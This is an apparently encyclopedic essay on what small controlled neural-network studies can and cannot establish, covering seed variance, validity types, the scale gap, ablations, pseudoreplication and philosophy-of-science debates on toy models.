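# Small controlled studies of neural networks and the reach of their claims

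## What a small controlled study is

A small controlled study of a neural network is an experiment on a network far smaller than those in commercial use. The researchers change one part of the set-up and hold the rest fixed, usually on a task they built themselves. Much of what people know about how neural networks learn, store information and fail comes from these experiments. The models people care about most can be thousands of times larger and handle users' ordinary text, so no one knows whether a small result applies to them until someone tests it.

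A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and passes on a transformed version of the sum. The weights are the network's parameters. A program sets their values through training, in which it repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far the output is from the right answer (the loss) and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) use the term "training recipe" for everything that researchers control about this process (architecture, data, settings, seeds).

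A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, typically the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. Runs that differ only in their seeds are repeats of the same experiment, but their results differ. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the spread for one recipe with 300 million parameters, using five runs per condition. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting values and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting values did and 0.0072 when only the data order did, so varying either alone produced most of the spread seen when both varied. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) assembled fifty training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Most runs followed much the same course, but a few were outliers, and a researcher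 with a single run cannot tell whether it is one of them.

A toy model is a network that researchers deliberately make small or simple so that they can study it completely. They often pair it with an engineered domain, a task or data source whose rules and correct answers they know in advance because they wrote them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, compares such tasks to the frictionless planes and vacuum chambers of physics. In one of them, networks train on biographies of invented people, so Allen-Zhu knows how much information there was to store. Results from an engineered domain are divided into test cells, each of which is one combination of experimental settings, such as a particular model size and task length with a particular module switched on. Two sizes, three lengths and a module that can be on or off make twelve cells, and each needs its own measurements.

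### Why researchers work small

The most obvious reason to keep a study small is money. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million. Recent frontier models take around 10²⁶ calculations to train. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), estimates that the whole population of the Earth, doing one calculation per person per second, would need about 400 million years to do that many. Webb and Ramapuram (2026), in *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, trained Cadmus, a network of 280 million parameters, for less than $200. The money spent training Grok 4 would pay for more than two million such networks. AI companies also run experiments before committing to a final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account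 for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went on the final training of released models, and part of the rest went on experiments at various scales.

Cheap runs also allow repeats, and without repeats a small difference means little. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text, a common size for university research, Allen-Zhu found that changing the random starting point (the seed) or reshuffling the data can move test scores by 2 to 4%. Many of the improvements researchers hope to detect at that size are around 2%. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote. When runs get expensive, researchers cut repeats first. In Part 4.2 of the same series, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained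 models of 8 billion parameters at roughly $100,000 a run, and used the budget to try two or three learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training) instead of repeating runs with different seeds.

Cadmus also makes answers easy to check. It works in an invented programming language of 65 instructions, where every sequence of instructions runs without error and comes out either true or false, so a computer can check any answer by running the program. Webb and Ramapuram also know what kinds of program the network was trained on, while nobody outside the company knows this about a large commercial model. On simple arithmetic programs in the new language, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95% and Cadmus scored 100%. When Webb and Ramapuram swapped the symbols around, so that "9" stood for six, for instance, GPT-5 could no longer do the task usefully, even though its prompt gave every new meaning.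 Associations from its earlier training had been helping it, and an experimenter cannot remove those. Cadmus has limits too. On equality comparisons between numbers outside its training range, its accuracy averaged 46%.

Being able to change one thing at a time matters most for claims about causes. To test Canon layers, a small add-on that mixes information between neighbouring tokens, Allen-Zhu trained Transformers in matched pairs that shared data, data order, seed and schedule, and differed only in the Canon recipe. That recipe also altered how the network encodes each token's position, so the test changed more than one thing, as often happens in experiments meant to isolate a single change.

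### A study from start to finish

In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) asked how well a small network can hold a list of new facts in a memory that doesn't grow. A Transformer, the design behind most current language models, stores a record for every token it reads in a cache, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A fast-weight network keeps a fixed-size table of numbers and updates it as tokens arrive. Earlier researchers had shown that such networks can recall associations, and Larson studied one small variant in detail.

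The task is a small engineered domain. Each episode picks 32 tokens at random and links them in a ring. The network reads 32 pairs, each made up of a token and its successor, which take up 224 tokens in total. It then gets a question that names one token and asks for the next in the ring. The program draws a new ring for every episode, so the network can't answer from anything it memorised in training. Larson took the network's answer to be whichever of the episode's 32 tokens it rated highest. Guessing would be right 1 time in 32, or 3.1%, and Larson registered a pass mark of three times that, 9.4%, in advance.

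The memory is a matrix $S$, and each token changes it by the rule

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1} k_t\right) k_t^{\top}$$

where $k_t$ is a key (the thing to look up), $v_t$ the value to store with it and $\beta_t$ the strength of the write. The keys have length one, so the rule amounts to this: find what the table now returns for the key, and move that towards the new value by a share $\beta_t$. To answer a query $q_t$, the network reads out $S_t q_t$. Two such tables, each 64 by 64 numbers of four bytes, come to 32,768 bytes, or 32 KiB. That figure leaves out the network's 14 million parameters and a further 24.54 MiB of fixed random vectors that go into the keys, none of which hold anything about a particular episode.

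Larson trained two other networks for comparison, on the same episodes, for the same 20,000 steps and with parameter counts within 2.8% of each other. One used a vector (a list of numbers) as its memory, and the other was a Transformer with its full cache. Larson trained each design with three seeds and tested it on the same 4,096 questions.

| Recall of 32 pairings (chance 3.1%) | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean |
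|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix memory | 99.95% | 100.00% | 99.90% | 99.95% |
| Vector memory | 3.22% | 3.27% | 3.69% | 3.39% |
| Transformer, full cache | 2.71% | 2.93% | 2.86% | 2.83% |

The matrix network led the vector network by 96.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 95.8 to 97.3. Larson had required in advance that the lower bound be above 30 points.

The bottom row of the table shows that a Transformer with its full cache did no better than guessing, even though it had every pairing available. Other researchers have found attention, the Transformer's way of looking back at earlier tokens, strong at recall. Larson then tried eleven configurations with three seeds each, using up to 44.6 million parameters and 60,000 steps. None passed the mark, and the cause remains unknown. Without a working Transformer, Larson could not compare how much memory each design needs for the same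 job, and makes no claim that the matrix network uses memory more efficiently. The vector network is also a weak comparison, because its memory is 64 times smaller and it writes by a different rule.

Larson put filler between the pairings and the question, stretching the context to 1,798 tokens, and accuracy stayed at 99.8% or above in every seed. The filler was one repeated token, so the network had no new pairings to store alongside the old ones. Recall in this network depends on the first of its two tables. Wiping that table just before the question cut accuracy to 3.39%, 0.12% and 0.02% in the three seeds, while wiping the second left it above 99%. Larson also fitted probes, small models that try to read a property from a network's internal activity. With the readouts Larson tried, the probes could not recover the stored values from the tables, but they did much better on the activity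 just before the network's output.

With 48 pairings, all three designs scored at chance. Larson gave that test one run per design and a quarter of the training, so a full memory or too little training would explain the failure equally well. The study's stated limits are that it used one small architecture, invented episodes and three seeds, and that it offers no evidence on natural text, pretrained models or the context lengths of models in use.

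### Four kinds of validity and the scale gap

König and colleagues sort the ways such a study can mislead into four types adapted from the social sciences. One is statistical validity, or whether an estimate from a finite, noisy sample reliably reflects the true quantity. Three seeds are few, but Larson's lead of 97 points is far larger than the spread between seeds, which is less than half a point. But three seeds would be weak evidence for a 2-point gain on the benchmarks that Allen-Zhu describes.

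An estimate has internal validity if it reflects a real causal effect. König and colleagues note that models with a new architecture may score higher than older ones without the architecture being the cause, because training data have also changed over the same years. Larson's experiment controls for this well. The networks trained on identical episodes for an equal number of steps, so swapping one network design for the other caused the difference.

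A study has construct validity if what it changes and what it measures match its research question. If the question is "does the matrix form of the memory help?", that swap is a poor match, because memory size and write rule changed along with the form. The measured outcome can also fail to match the question. In a side experiment, Larson set targets either one or two steps along the ring, but the code never gave the network the number of steps. Three of nine matrix runs scored between 33% and 48%, far above the pass mark. Larson reports these scores but does not treat them as evidence of two-step recall, because the network had no input specifying when to recall two steps.

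External validity, the last type, concerns whether an effect found under one training recipe holds under the recipe one cares about. König and colleagues make this exact with the recipe-specific treatment effect:

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

Here $\psi$ is the training recipe, $a$ is the change under study (the "treatment") and $y$ is the outcome. Researchers estimate the expected value, $\mathbb{E}$, by averaging over repeated runs. The effect $\tau$ is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, with the rest of the recipe held fixed. For Larson, $a$ is replacing the vector design with the matrix design, $y$ is recall accuracy, and the estimate of $\tau$ is 0.9995 − 0.0339 = 0.9656.

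The recipe $\psi$ sits inside the formula, so the effect belongs to that recipe. A larger model has a different recipe and its own effect, and the scale gap is the difference between the two:

$$\text{scale gap} = \tau(a, y; \psi_{\text{small}}) - \tau(a, y; \psi_{\text{large}})$$

König and colleagues call the small recipe externally valid when the gap between the two effects is zero. A developer who only wants to pick the better of two designs, for example, can tolerate a large gap as long as the effect keeps its sign. But small runs measure only the effect at the small size. To learn the effect at the larger size, someone has to train at that size or assume that the effect stays constant or changes regularly with size, as people do when they use a proxy model (a small model trained to predict what a large one would do).

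Researchers sometimes assume in a single sentence that results from a small model carry over to larger ones. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports experiments with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on "impossible" languages, which are artificial languages that break the patterns of human language. The paper compares GPT-2 small to the white mouse of biology and asserts that well-tested experiments on it "can be easily transferred to most LLMs" because they share its architecture. Its next paragraph predicts that far more powerful models would give less clear results, because they could master impossible languages by memory alone. The paper therefore predicts a difference between small and large models just after assuming there is none. Even if every measurement on GPT-2 small is correct, only an analogy supports the claim about most LLMs.

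## What kinds of claim a small study can support

The argument about GPT-2 small went from a claim about one model to a claim about most models without new evidence. Research on neural networks makes at least six kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence. The table lists them roughly in order of how much evidence they need.

| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
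| The system runs | One complete run that ends with output of the right form | A crash or malformed output under the stated conditions |
| The effect can occur | One instance, checked closely enough to exclude errors and other explanations | A proof that it is impossible |
| The change causes the effect in these test cells | Runs that differ only in the change, with several seeds in each cell | More repeats, or a fairer comparison, in which the difference vanishes |
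| This mechanism produces the effect | Interventions inside the network that alter its behaviour as this mechanism predicts and rival ones do not | The behaviour survives with the mechanism disabled and no backup taking over |
| The effect holds in other models | Tests on several models, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out | For "all models", one clear exception; for "most models", a fair sample in which at least half are exceptions |
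| The effect holds at scale or in ordinary use | Measurements on large models or real inputs, or a forecasting rule with a record of correct predictions at that distance | A measurement there in which the effect is gone or reversed |

A project doesn't have to establish these claims in order. A company can run two versions of a model on live traffic and learn that one makes fewer errors without knowing why. A researcher can work out a mechanism in one network and never study any others. The mistake is to gather evidence for the claim in one row of the table and then state the claim in a lower row.

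### What one success or one failure proves

Let $M$ be the set of networks under discussion and $E(x)$ the statement that network $x$ shows the effect. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- $\exists x \in M: E(x)$, or "at least one network shows the effect";
- $\forall x \in M: \neg E(x)$, or "no network shows the effect";
- $P_{x \sim D}(E(x)) = p$, or "a share $p$ of the networks in some population $D$ show the effect".

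A single example proves the existence claim and so refutes the claim that no network shows the effect. But $p$ could still have almost any value, such as nine in ten or one in a billion, because the experimenter built the example instead of drawing it at random from $D$.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) deliberately uses an existence argument against the view that language models only recombine patterns of words and never work through meaning. The experiment gave tasks modelled on invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two versions of Qwen, one with step-by-step reasoning switched on and one with it off. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule, and nearly every rule had three differently worded prompts in case the results depended on the wording. The study did not search for the settings at which the models did best, because one counterexample at any setting is enough to refute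 a claim that something never happens. But the argument depends on the outputs being real counterexamples. If a critic can explain them without appealing to meaning, more outputs of the same kind won't help.

An existence claim is also narrower than it sounds. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist for papers that use other people's models. The checklist treats a bare existence claim as the claim that at least one model behaved in a specific way at a specific time. Expecting the same behaviour next month is a generalisation, and so is crediting the model with a capacity or trait. By this standard, "the model solved the puzzle on 3 May" is an existence claim, while "the model can solve such puzzles" is a generalisation.

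Failures are harder to learn from. Suppose a theory $T$ predicts an outcome $O$, say that a small Transformer will learn a certain task, and the network doesn't learn it. The prediction also relied on background assumptions $A$: the network was big enough to hold a solution, training ran for long enough, the learning rate suited the task and the code had no bugs. So the logic is

$$(T \land A) \rightarrow O, \quad \neg O \quad \vdash \quad \neg T \lor \neg A$$

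and the failure shows only that the theory or one of the assumptions is false. Usually the assumptions are easier to doubt. When Larson's Transformers did no better than guessing at recall, which attention usually handles well, the sensible suspicion fell on the set-up.

A researcher who wants to use a failure as evidence has to defend $A$ directly. Setting the weights by hand to values that solve the task proves that the network is big enough. Training the same network successfully on an easier version of the task shows that the code and the training procedure basically work. The failing design should also get as much tuning as the design that beat it. Even then, the result covers only the recipes that the researcher tried. The claim that no network of this kind can do the task needs a proof, which is sometimes simple. For example, a memory with 100 possible states cannot keep 200 different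 lists apart, however the network is trained. A single clean failure is decisive only against a claim of the form "every run of this recipe succeeds".

### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

Psychologists had a version of this argument in the 1980s. Critics complained that laboratory experiments were too artificial to reveal much about life outside. The psychologist Douglas Mook replied in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that many experiments were never meant to predict life outside. Some show that a thing can happen at all, even if it rarely does. Others show that an effect is strong enough to appear under conditions that ought to prevent it, or create conditions that exist nowhere else. Mook's central case, though, is the experiment that tests a theory. Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, spelled out the logic more formally, and together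 they give this argument:

1. The aim of the experiment is to find out whether a theory is true. It is not to estimate what usually happens.
2. The theory implies that under certain conditions a certain result must follow.
3. The conditions may be artificial, as long as the theory covers them.
4. The experimenter creates the conditions and looks for the result.
5. If the result doesn't appear, the theory is false. If it does appear, the theory has survived a test that it could have failed.
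6. None of these steps assumes that the conditions resemble the outside world, so a lack of resemblance is no objection to the experiment.

In Mook's account, the theory predicts what should happen in the laboratory, rather than the laboratory result predicting what will happen outside it. If the theory survives the test, people then use it to understand the world.

Chow adds that resemblance can even be a hindrance. Suppose someone finds a wet freeway and wonders whether it rained or somebody washed the road. Wet leaves at the top of a tall tree are better evidence than wet streets in the next town, even though the streets are more like the freeway, because washing could also explain wet streets but not wet treetops. Similarly, someone who suspects that a language model answers from memory and ignores the text it is given will learn more from a text full of invented facts than from a real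 encyclopedia article, because the model could answer correctly about the real article either from memory or by reading it.

Chow's example from psychology is Saul Sternberg's 1969 memory experiment, in which people memorised one, two or four digits and then said whether a test digit was among them. If the mind checks all the digits at once, response times should stay the same as the list grows. If it checks them one by one and stops at a match, times should rise half as steeply for digits on the list as for digits not on it, because the search for a listed digit ends on average about halfway through. If it always checks the whole list, times should rise equally steeply for both. Because the three theories predict different patterns of response times, the experiment can distinguish between them even though the task is artificial.

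The argument is valid, but two of its steps are weaker than they look. Step 5 has the same problem as failures in toy models, because a missing result may mean that the experimenter never created the required conditions. Chow also calls a theory that passes "probably true", but passing shows only that this test has not refuted it. How much support the theory gains depends on whether rival theories predicted a different result. For neural networks, step 3 matters most. A theory of how any Transformer retrieves a fact covers toy Transformers, so a toy can refute it, but a toy experiment cannot test a theory about what happens only above a hundred billion parameters.

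### When nobody states the theory

Mook defends experiments that test a theory, but many papers never say which theory they are testing. They report that a new module raised accuracy on a toy task, and it is hard to tell what claim anyone would have had to abandon if accuracy had stayed the same. Such papers often fit what Chow, following Mook, calls the agricultural model of experimentation. A researcher who tries a fertiliser on a test plot wants to know whether farmers should spread it on their fields, so the soil and seed in the plot need to be like theirs. Similarly, someone who tests a module on a small network to decide whether to put it into a large one needs the small network to resemble the large one. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983), in *Beyond External Validity*, drew a similar distinction in consumer research, arguing that external validity matters less than other kinds of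 validity when the aim is to test theory.

Inbar (2020), in *Unjustified Generalization*, criticises social psychology on this point. Inbar agrees with Mook that an existence proof is fine when that is what interests people. But people are often interested in the research because of a real problem, which the experiment implicitly promises to explain. Inbar's main example is stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when they worry about confirming a negative stereotype of their group. Even a large laboratory effect that appeared every time would show only that stereotypes can affect scores in some circumstances, which few people doubted. It would not show how much of the gap between groups in real exams comes from stereotype threat. Leading researchers in the field nevertheless told the US Supreme Court in a brief that standardised tests often underestimate students from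 some minority groups. Inbar cites a 2019 review in which the effect was smaller in studies that more closely resembled a high-stakes exam.

Many laboratory effects in psychology also appear in the field. In 1999 Craig Anderson and colleagues compared laboratory and field results on 38 topics and found a lot of agreement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. Greg Mitchell later extended the comparison to 217 pairs of results. Agreement varied with the branch of psychology and the size of the effect, and some effects changed sign. To know whether a particular effect carries over, researchers have to measure it in both settings.

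A reader can sort papers on small networks by asking which result would have counted against a paper's claim. If there is a clear answer, and the claim covers the networks in the experiment, Mook's argument applies. If a different result would only have meant not recommending a module, the paper is making a forecast about other networks and needs evidence from them.

### Explaining how something could happen

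Philosophers of science use "toy model" for a very simple and deliberately unrealistic description of a phenomenon. Such descriptions are false, so it is puzzling that scientists learn from them. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, answer by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A how-actually explanation gives the factors that produced the phenomenon, while a how-possibly explanation gives factors that could produce it and leaves open whether they did.

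Their main example of a how-possibly explanation is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Agents of two colours start at random positions on a grid. Each moves to a free spot nearby if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the grid has separated into blocks of one colour, even though the agents would stay put in a mixed area. So segregation doesn't have to come from strongly racist attitudes. The model doesn't show that segregation in Chicago came about this way, since it leaves out income and education, and the people of Chicago never started from random positions.

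A model of the solar system that contains only the Sun and one planet is also false, but physicists can use Newton's mechanics, a well-confirmed theory, to add the other planets and calculate a better orbit. Reutlinger and colleagues therefore hold that a toy model of this sort can explain what actually happens. Schelling's model has no such theory to support it. One could make a free-standing model more realistic by hand, as the sociologist Peter Hedström did with a simulation of unemployment in Stockholm that had 87,924 agents, but the model then becomes too complicated for anyone to understand, which defeats its purpose.

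A small trained network has one advantage over Schelling's grid, because it is itself a neural network rather than a description of one. If researchers work out how it does a task, they have a how-actually explanation of that network. For a larger network, they have only a how-possibly explanation until someone looks for the same mechanism there. Deep learning has no established theory that would let them calculate the effects of extra size, as Newton's theory lets astronomers calculate the effects of extra planets. How-possibly explanations are still useful because they give researchers something definite to improve on. For example, in one toy model of incomes, pairs of agents pool all their money and split it at random. Researchers in econophysics, which borrows its models from statistical physics, then let the agents keep some savings, and the new version matched real income data more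 closely.

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that a simple model can explain real systems without having much in common with them, provided that a separate argument shows why the differences don't matter. On their view, a crude grid of moving particles can explain how real fluids flow because physicists can show that large-scale flow doesn't depend on molecular details. Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that this account can't explain why the model explains the fluid and not the other way round. Lange also thinks the account may reduce to the ordinary view that models explain through the features they share with their targets. Either way, someone who wants to treat a small network as a minimal model needs an argument that size makes no difference to the effect. A shared architecture isn't enough, because it doesn't show that the differences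 between the networks are irrelevant.

### Two invented cases

Companies often round a network's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. Suppose a company lets its staff skip retesting after rounding because it believes that rounding never changes an answer to which a network gave a probability above 99%. An engineer then trains a toy network with 10,000 weights and finds one input on which rounding changes an answer that had a probability of 99.5%. Once the engineer has ruled out a bug, this single example disproves the company's belief, which was supposed to hold for every network, even though the input is bizarre and took three weeks to find. Rounding may still be safe enough for the company's own models, but the company needs a different reason to think so.

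A hospital that uses a large model to summarise patients' notes might want to know how often switching to a rounded version would make a summary leave out a drug dose. At 2,000 summaries a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one omitted dose every five days, and 1 in 100 would mean twenty a day. The engineer's toy network is consistent with either rate. The engineer searched for three weeks to find that example, which did no harm in the first case but makes the example useless for estimating frequency here. Inbar quotes the psychologist William McGuire's remark that a stubborn enough researcher can always find some setting in which a predicted relationship appears.

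The hospital should instead draw notes at random from its own files, run both versions of the model on them and count the lost doses. If it finds none in 3,000 notes, it can be 95% confident that the loss rate is below about 1 in 1,000 notes, which still allows up to two lost doses a day. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 notes with no lost doses.

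## What a comparison inside test cells establishes

The hospital's two models would read the same notes, so only the rounding or chance could explain a difference in lost doses. Researchers who train networks in a grid of test cells likewise try to compare two cells that differ in only one setting, but they can easily overlook another difference.

### Matched controls and flawed tasks

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) first compared a memory-free network with an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step. Each agent searched a small grid for a red ball and saw only the patch in front of it, so remembering what it had already seen should have helped. The LSTM agent won by 25 percentage points, but memory of the grid may not explain the whole gap, because the LSTM was also 3.9 times larger and could count steps. Counting steps was useful in itself, since every episode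 ended after 32 steps and the reward for the ball shrank with time.

Reveron-Fonseca then trained networks that separated these differences and tested them on 64 new maps. A memory-free network as large as the LSTM scored within 3.3 points of it when given the time step as input. Without the time step, the extra size brought no measurable benefit. With the time step, the small memory-free network came within about 5 points of the LSTM, and so did an LSTM whose memory the program erased at every step. Swapping one design for the other had caused the original gap, but most of that gap had little to do with remembering the grid, because the task happened to favour any network that could count time steps.

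A task can also leak its answers. Suppose the program behind Larson's rings had always tested the last pairing. A network could then have scored 100% by copying the last token it read, with no memory of the other 31 pairings. To catch a leak, a researcher can remove or swap the evidence and check that accuracy falls to chance. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Memory as a Cache*, ran such checks on SMem, a language model design that cuts its context into blocks and encodes each one separately. They replaced every token from position 800 onwards with random ones. The predictions for earlier positions did not change, so SMem was not using the text it had to predict. They also gave each text the stored memory of a different text, and the loss rose by 0.83 to 1.07, so SMem does use its memory.

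### Ablations and interactions

An ablation removes one part of a system to measure how much worse the system performs. Testing four parts this way takes only five cells, one for the full system and one for each removal. But *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out that this design cannot reveal when two parts help only in combination. Removing either part eliminates the whole gain, so each looks responsible for all of it, even though adding either part alone would have no benefit.

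One component can also compensate for the loss of another. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the second year should be later than the first. Disabling one component lowered the model's score by 0.374 and disabling another lowered it by 0.517, a total of 0.891. Disabling both at once lowered it by 1.107, so disabling them separately understated how much the pair mattered.

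A factorial design measures this by running every combination. Let $M_{ab}$ be the score with part A present ($a=1$) or absent ($a=0$), and likewise for part B. The interaction, in the form that *CONCORD-Rec* (2026) uses, is

$$I = M_{11} - M_{10} - M_{01} + M_{00}$$

$I$ is zero when the parts' combined benefit equals the sum of their separate benefits, positive when it is larger, and negative when the benefits overlap. For the two GPT-2 components, $I = 0.374 + 0.517 - 1.107 = -0.216$.

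Four on-off parts make 16 combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators* tested eight of them, chosen so that an interaction between two parts could not be mistaken for the effect of a single part. With only eight combinations, however, the interactions between different pairs get mixed up with one another. Two of the four parts also used the same file checker, so the experiment could not fully separate their effects.

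Averages over a grid can hide interactions. Suppose researchers test a module at two model sizes and three task lengths. If it adds 12 points in one of the six cells and nothing in the other five, the average gain is 2 points, which doesn't match the gain in any cell. If it adds 6 points in three cells and subtracts 6 in the other three, the average is zero. Researchers should therefore report the gain in each cell as well as the average, though with equal numbers of runs per cell, the standard error of a single cell's gain is about 2.4 times that of the average.

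### One trained model is one data point

A score from 10,000 test questions looks precise, but if one trained model gave all the answers, they all depend on the luck of one seed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls it pseudoreplication to count such answers as independent observations. If researchers train $S$ models with different seeds and test each on $n$ fresh items, the variance of the mean score is

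$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{S\,n}$$

Adding items shrinks only the second term. For example, a recipe might average 80% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between seeds. Its seed variance is then 1 squared percentage point. Each answer is right or wrong, so the item variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, or 1,600 squared percentage points.

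| Models trained | Items per model | Seed term | Item term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.0016 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

Treating the 10,000 answers of a single model as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 points, well under half the true figure. A single run can't be used to correct this, because it gives no estimate of how much seeds differ. When all the models are tested on the same items, another error term comes from items that are hard for every model, and extra seeds don't reduce it. Reveron-Fonseca notes that this term cancels when two designs are compared.

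Sometimes the seed decides which method looks better. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested a self-improvement method based on majority voting on the same 175 problems with three seeds. With one seed, the model gained 20 problems and lost 11 it used to solve. With the other two seeds, it gained 19 and lost 29, and gained 18 and lost 24. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared variants of a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into readable parts. The same variant scored best with all three seeds on only 9 of the 34 metrics.

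The number of seeds a study needs depends on what it measures. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid task, about ten pairs of runs would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task would require about a hundred pairs, because 76% of the variation in that verdict came from randomness in the evaluation.

The unit of analysis should match the claim, so it is not always the seed. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) makes claims about people, so it bases its intervals on participants and households and treats agreement between its five seeds as a consistency check. Five pairs could not reach the usual 5% significance level on the standard signed-rank test anyway, because the smallest possible p-value, when all five point the same way, is 2/32, or 6.25%. *Threshold-Based Selection for Continuous Optimization* (2026) reports 13,920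 runs of an optimisation algorithm, but its statistics use the 29 test functions as the unit because the question was how the algorithm performs across functions.

### The evidence for SMem at three sizes

Wang and Liu compared SMem with a Transformer of nearly the same size, trained on the same text in the same order. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The two designs in each pair of runs used the same seed, so subtracting one score from the other removes any effect of the seed that was common to both.

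For $S$ pairs with mean difference $\bar{d}$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval is $\bar{d} \pm t\,s/\sqrt{S}$. The multiplier $t$ is 4.30 for three pairs, 12.71 for two, and undefined for one. The table shows SMem's perplexity minus the Transformer's, so a negative number means SMem did better. Warm-up means starting training with a low learning rate and raising it gradually.

| Recipe | Parameters | Difference for each seed | Mean | 95% interval |
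|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 160 million | −1.379, −1.497, −1.307 | −1.394 | −1.63 to −1.16 |
| No warm-up | 410 million | −0.78, −1.10 | −0.94 | −2.97 to +1.09 |
| No warm-up | 1.5 billion | −0.20 | −0.20 | none |
| Warm-up | 160 million | +0.422, +0.464, +0.448 | +0.445 | +0.39 to +0.50 |
| Warm-up | 410 million | +0.418, +0.395 | +0.407 | +0.26 to +0.55 |

Without warm-up, SMem won every pair, but the evidence is weaker for the larger models. At 160 million parameters, the interval excludes zero by a wide margin. At 410 million, it is more than eight times as wide and includes zero, mostly because two pairs give a poor estimate of the spread between seeds. At 1.5 billion, there is only one pair, so no interval can be calculated. Using the spread from 160 million parameters would give −0.61 to +0.21, but that spread may not hold at the larger size. SMem therefore led at all three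 sizes in these runs, but only the smallest size provides strong evidence that it would lead again with new seeds.

Adding warm-up to the training recipe reversed the result. Wang and Liu had chosen the recipe without warm-up during early tests of SMem, so the Transformer was under-tuned. They then set a rule to redo the comparison if a better recipe improved the 410-million-parameter Transformer by more than 1%, and warm-up improved it by 9.4%. At 160 million parameters, warm-up cut the Transformer's perplexity by 10.8% and SMem's by 4.8%, enough to put the Transformer ahead with every seed. The interaction between design and recipe is 0.445 − (−1.394) = 1.84 points, larger than the gap between the designs under either recipe.

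Before the main runs, Wang and Liu predicted that SMem would trail by at most about 2% at 410 million parameters, because in small pilots it had trailed by 6.3%, 4.4% and 2.9% as the networks got wider. In the main runs it led by 4.4% without warm-up and trailed by 2.1% with warm-up. The second result is close to the forecast, but it came from a recipe they had not planned to use.

### Yarkoni on what the statistics treat as sampled

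The interval of −1.63 to −1.16 describes what new seeds would do under one recipe. It doesn't contain the +0.445 that Wang and Liu measured after changing the recipe, and the calculation didn't allow for such a change. Yarkoni (2020) argues in *The generalizability crisis* that psychologists constantly draw conclusions broader than their statistics support. A verbal claim covers some set of possible observations, while a statistical test covers those that researchers could get by redrawing whatever their model treats as a random sample. The test supports the claim only if the two sets are roughly the same.

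Psychologists usually treat the participants as a random sample and the materials as fixed, then write as if they had sampled both. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* gives two possible titles for one brain-imaging paper. In the first, a region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but a test that accounts only for differences between people supports only the first.

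Yarkoni's main example is verbal overshadowing, the finding that people who describe a criminal's face in words are later worse at recognising it. A replication at 31 sites with more than 2,000 participants found the effect in one of two conditions, and its report described the effect as robust. Every site showed the same video of one face. Yarkoni refitted the data with an extra term for differences between videos. The size of that term could not be estimated from one video, so Yarkoni tried several values. A variance of 0.05, less than the variance of 0.075 between sites, was enough for the 95% interval to include zero. With a variance of 0.5, chosen to represent every factor the study did not vary, the interval ran from −0.8 to 0.91, almost the full range of possible values.

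These results depend on variances that Yarkoni assumed, but leaving the term out assumes a variance of zero, which is harder to defend. The SMem runs allow a similar calculation with measured numbers. If the two recipes were random draws from all reasonable recipes, the 95% interval for SMem's average effect at 160 million parameters would run from −12.2 to +11.2 points. The recipes weren't drawn at random, but the calculation gives an idea of how little can be learned about recipes in general from two of them.

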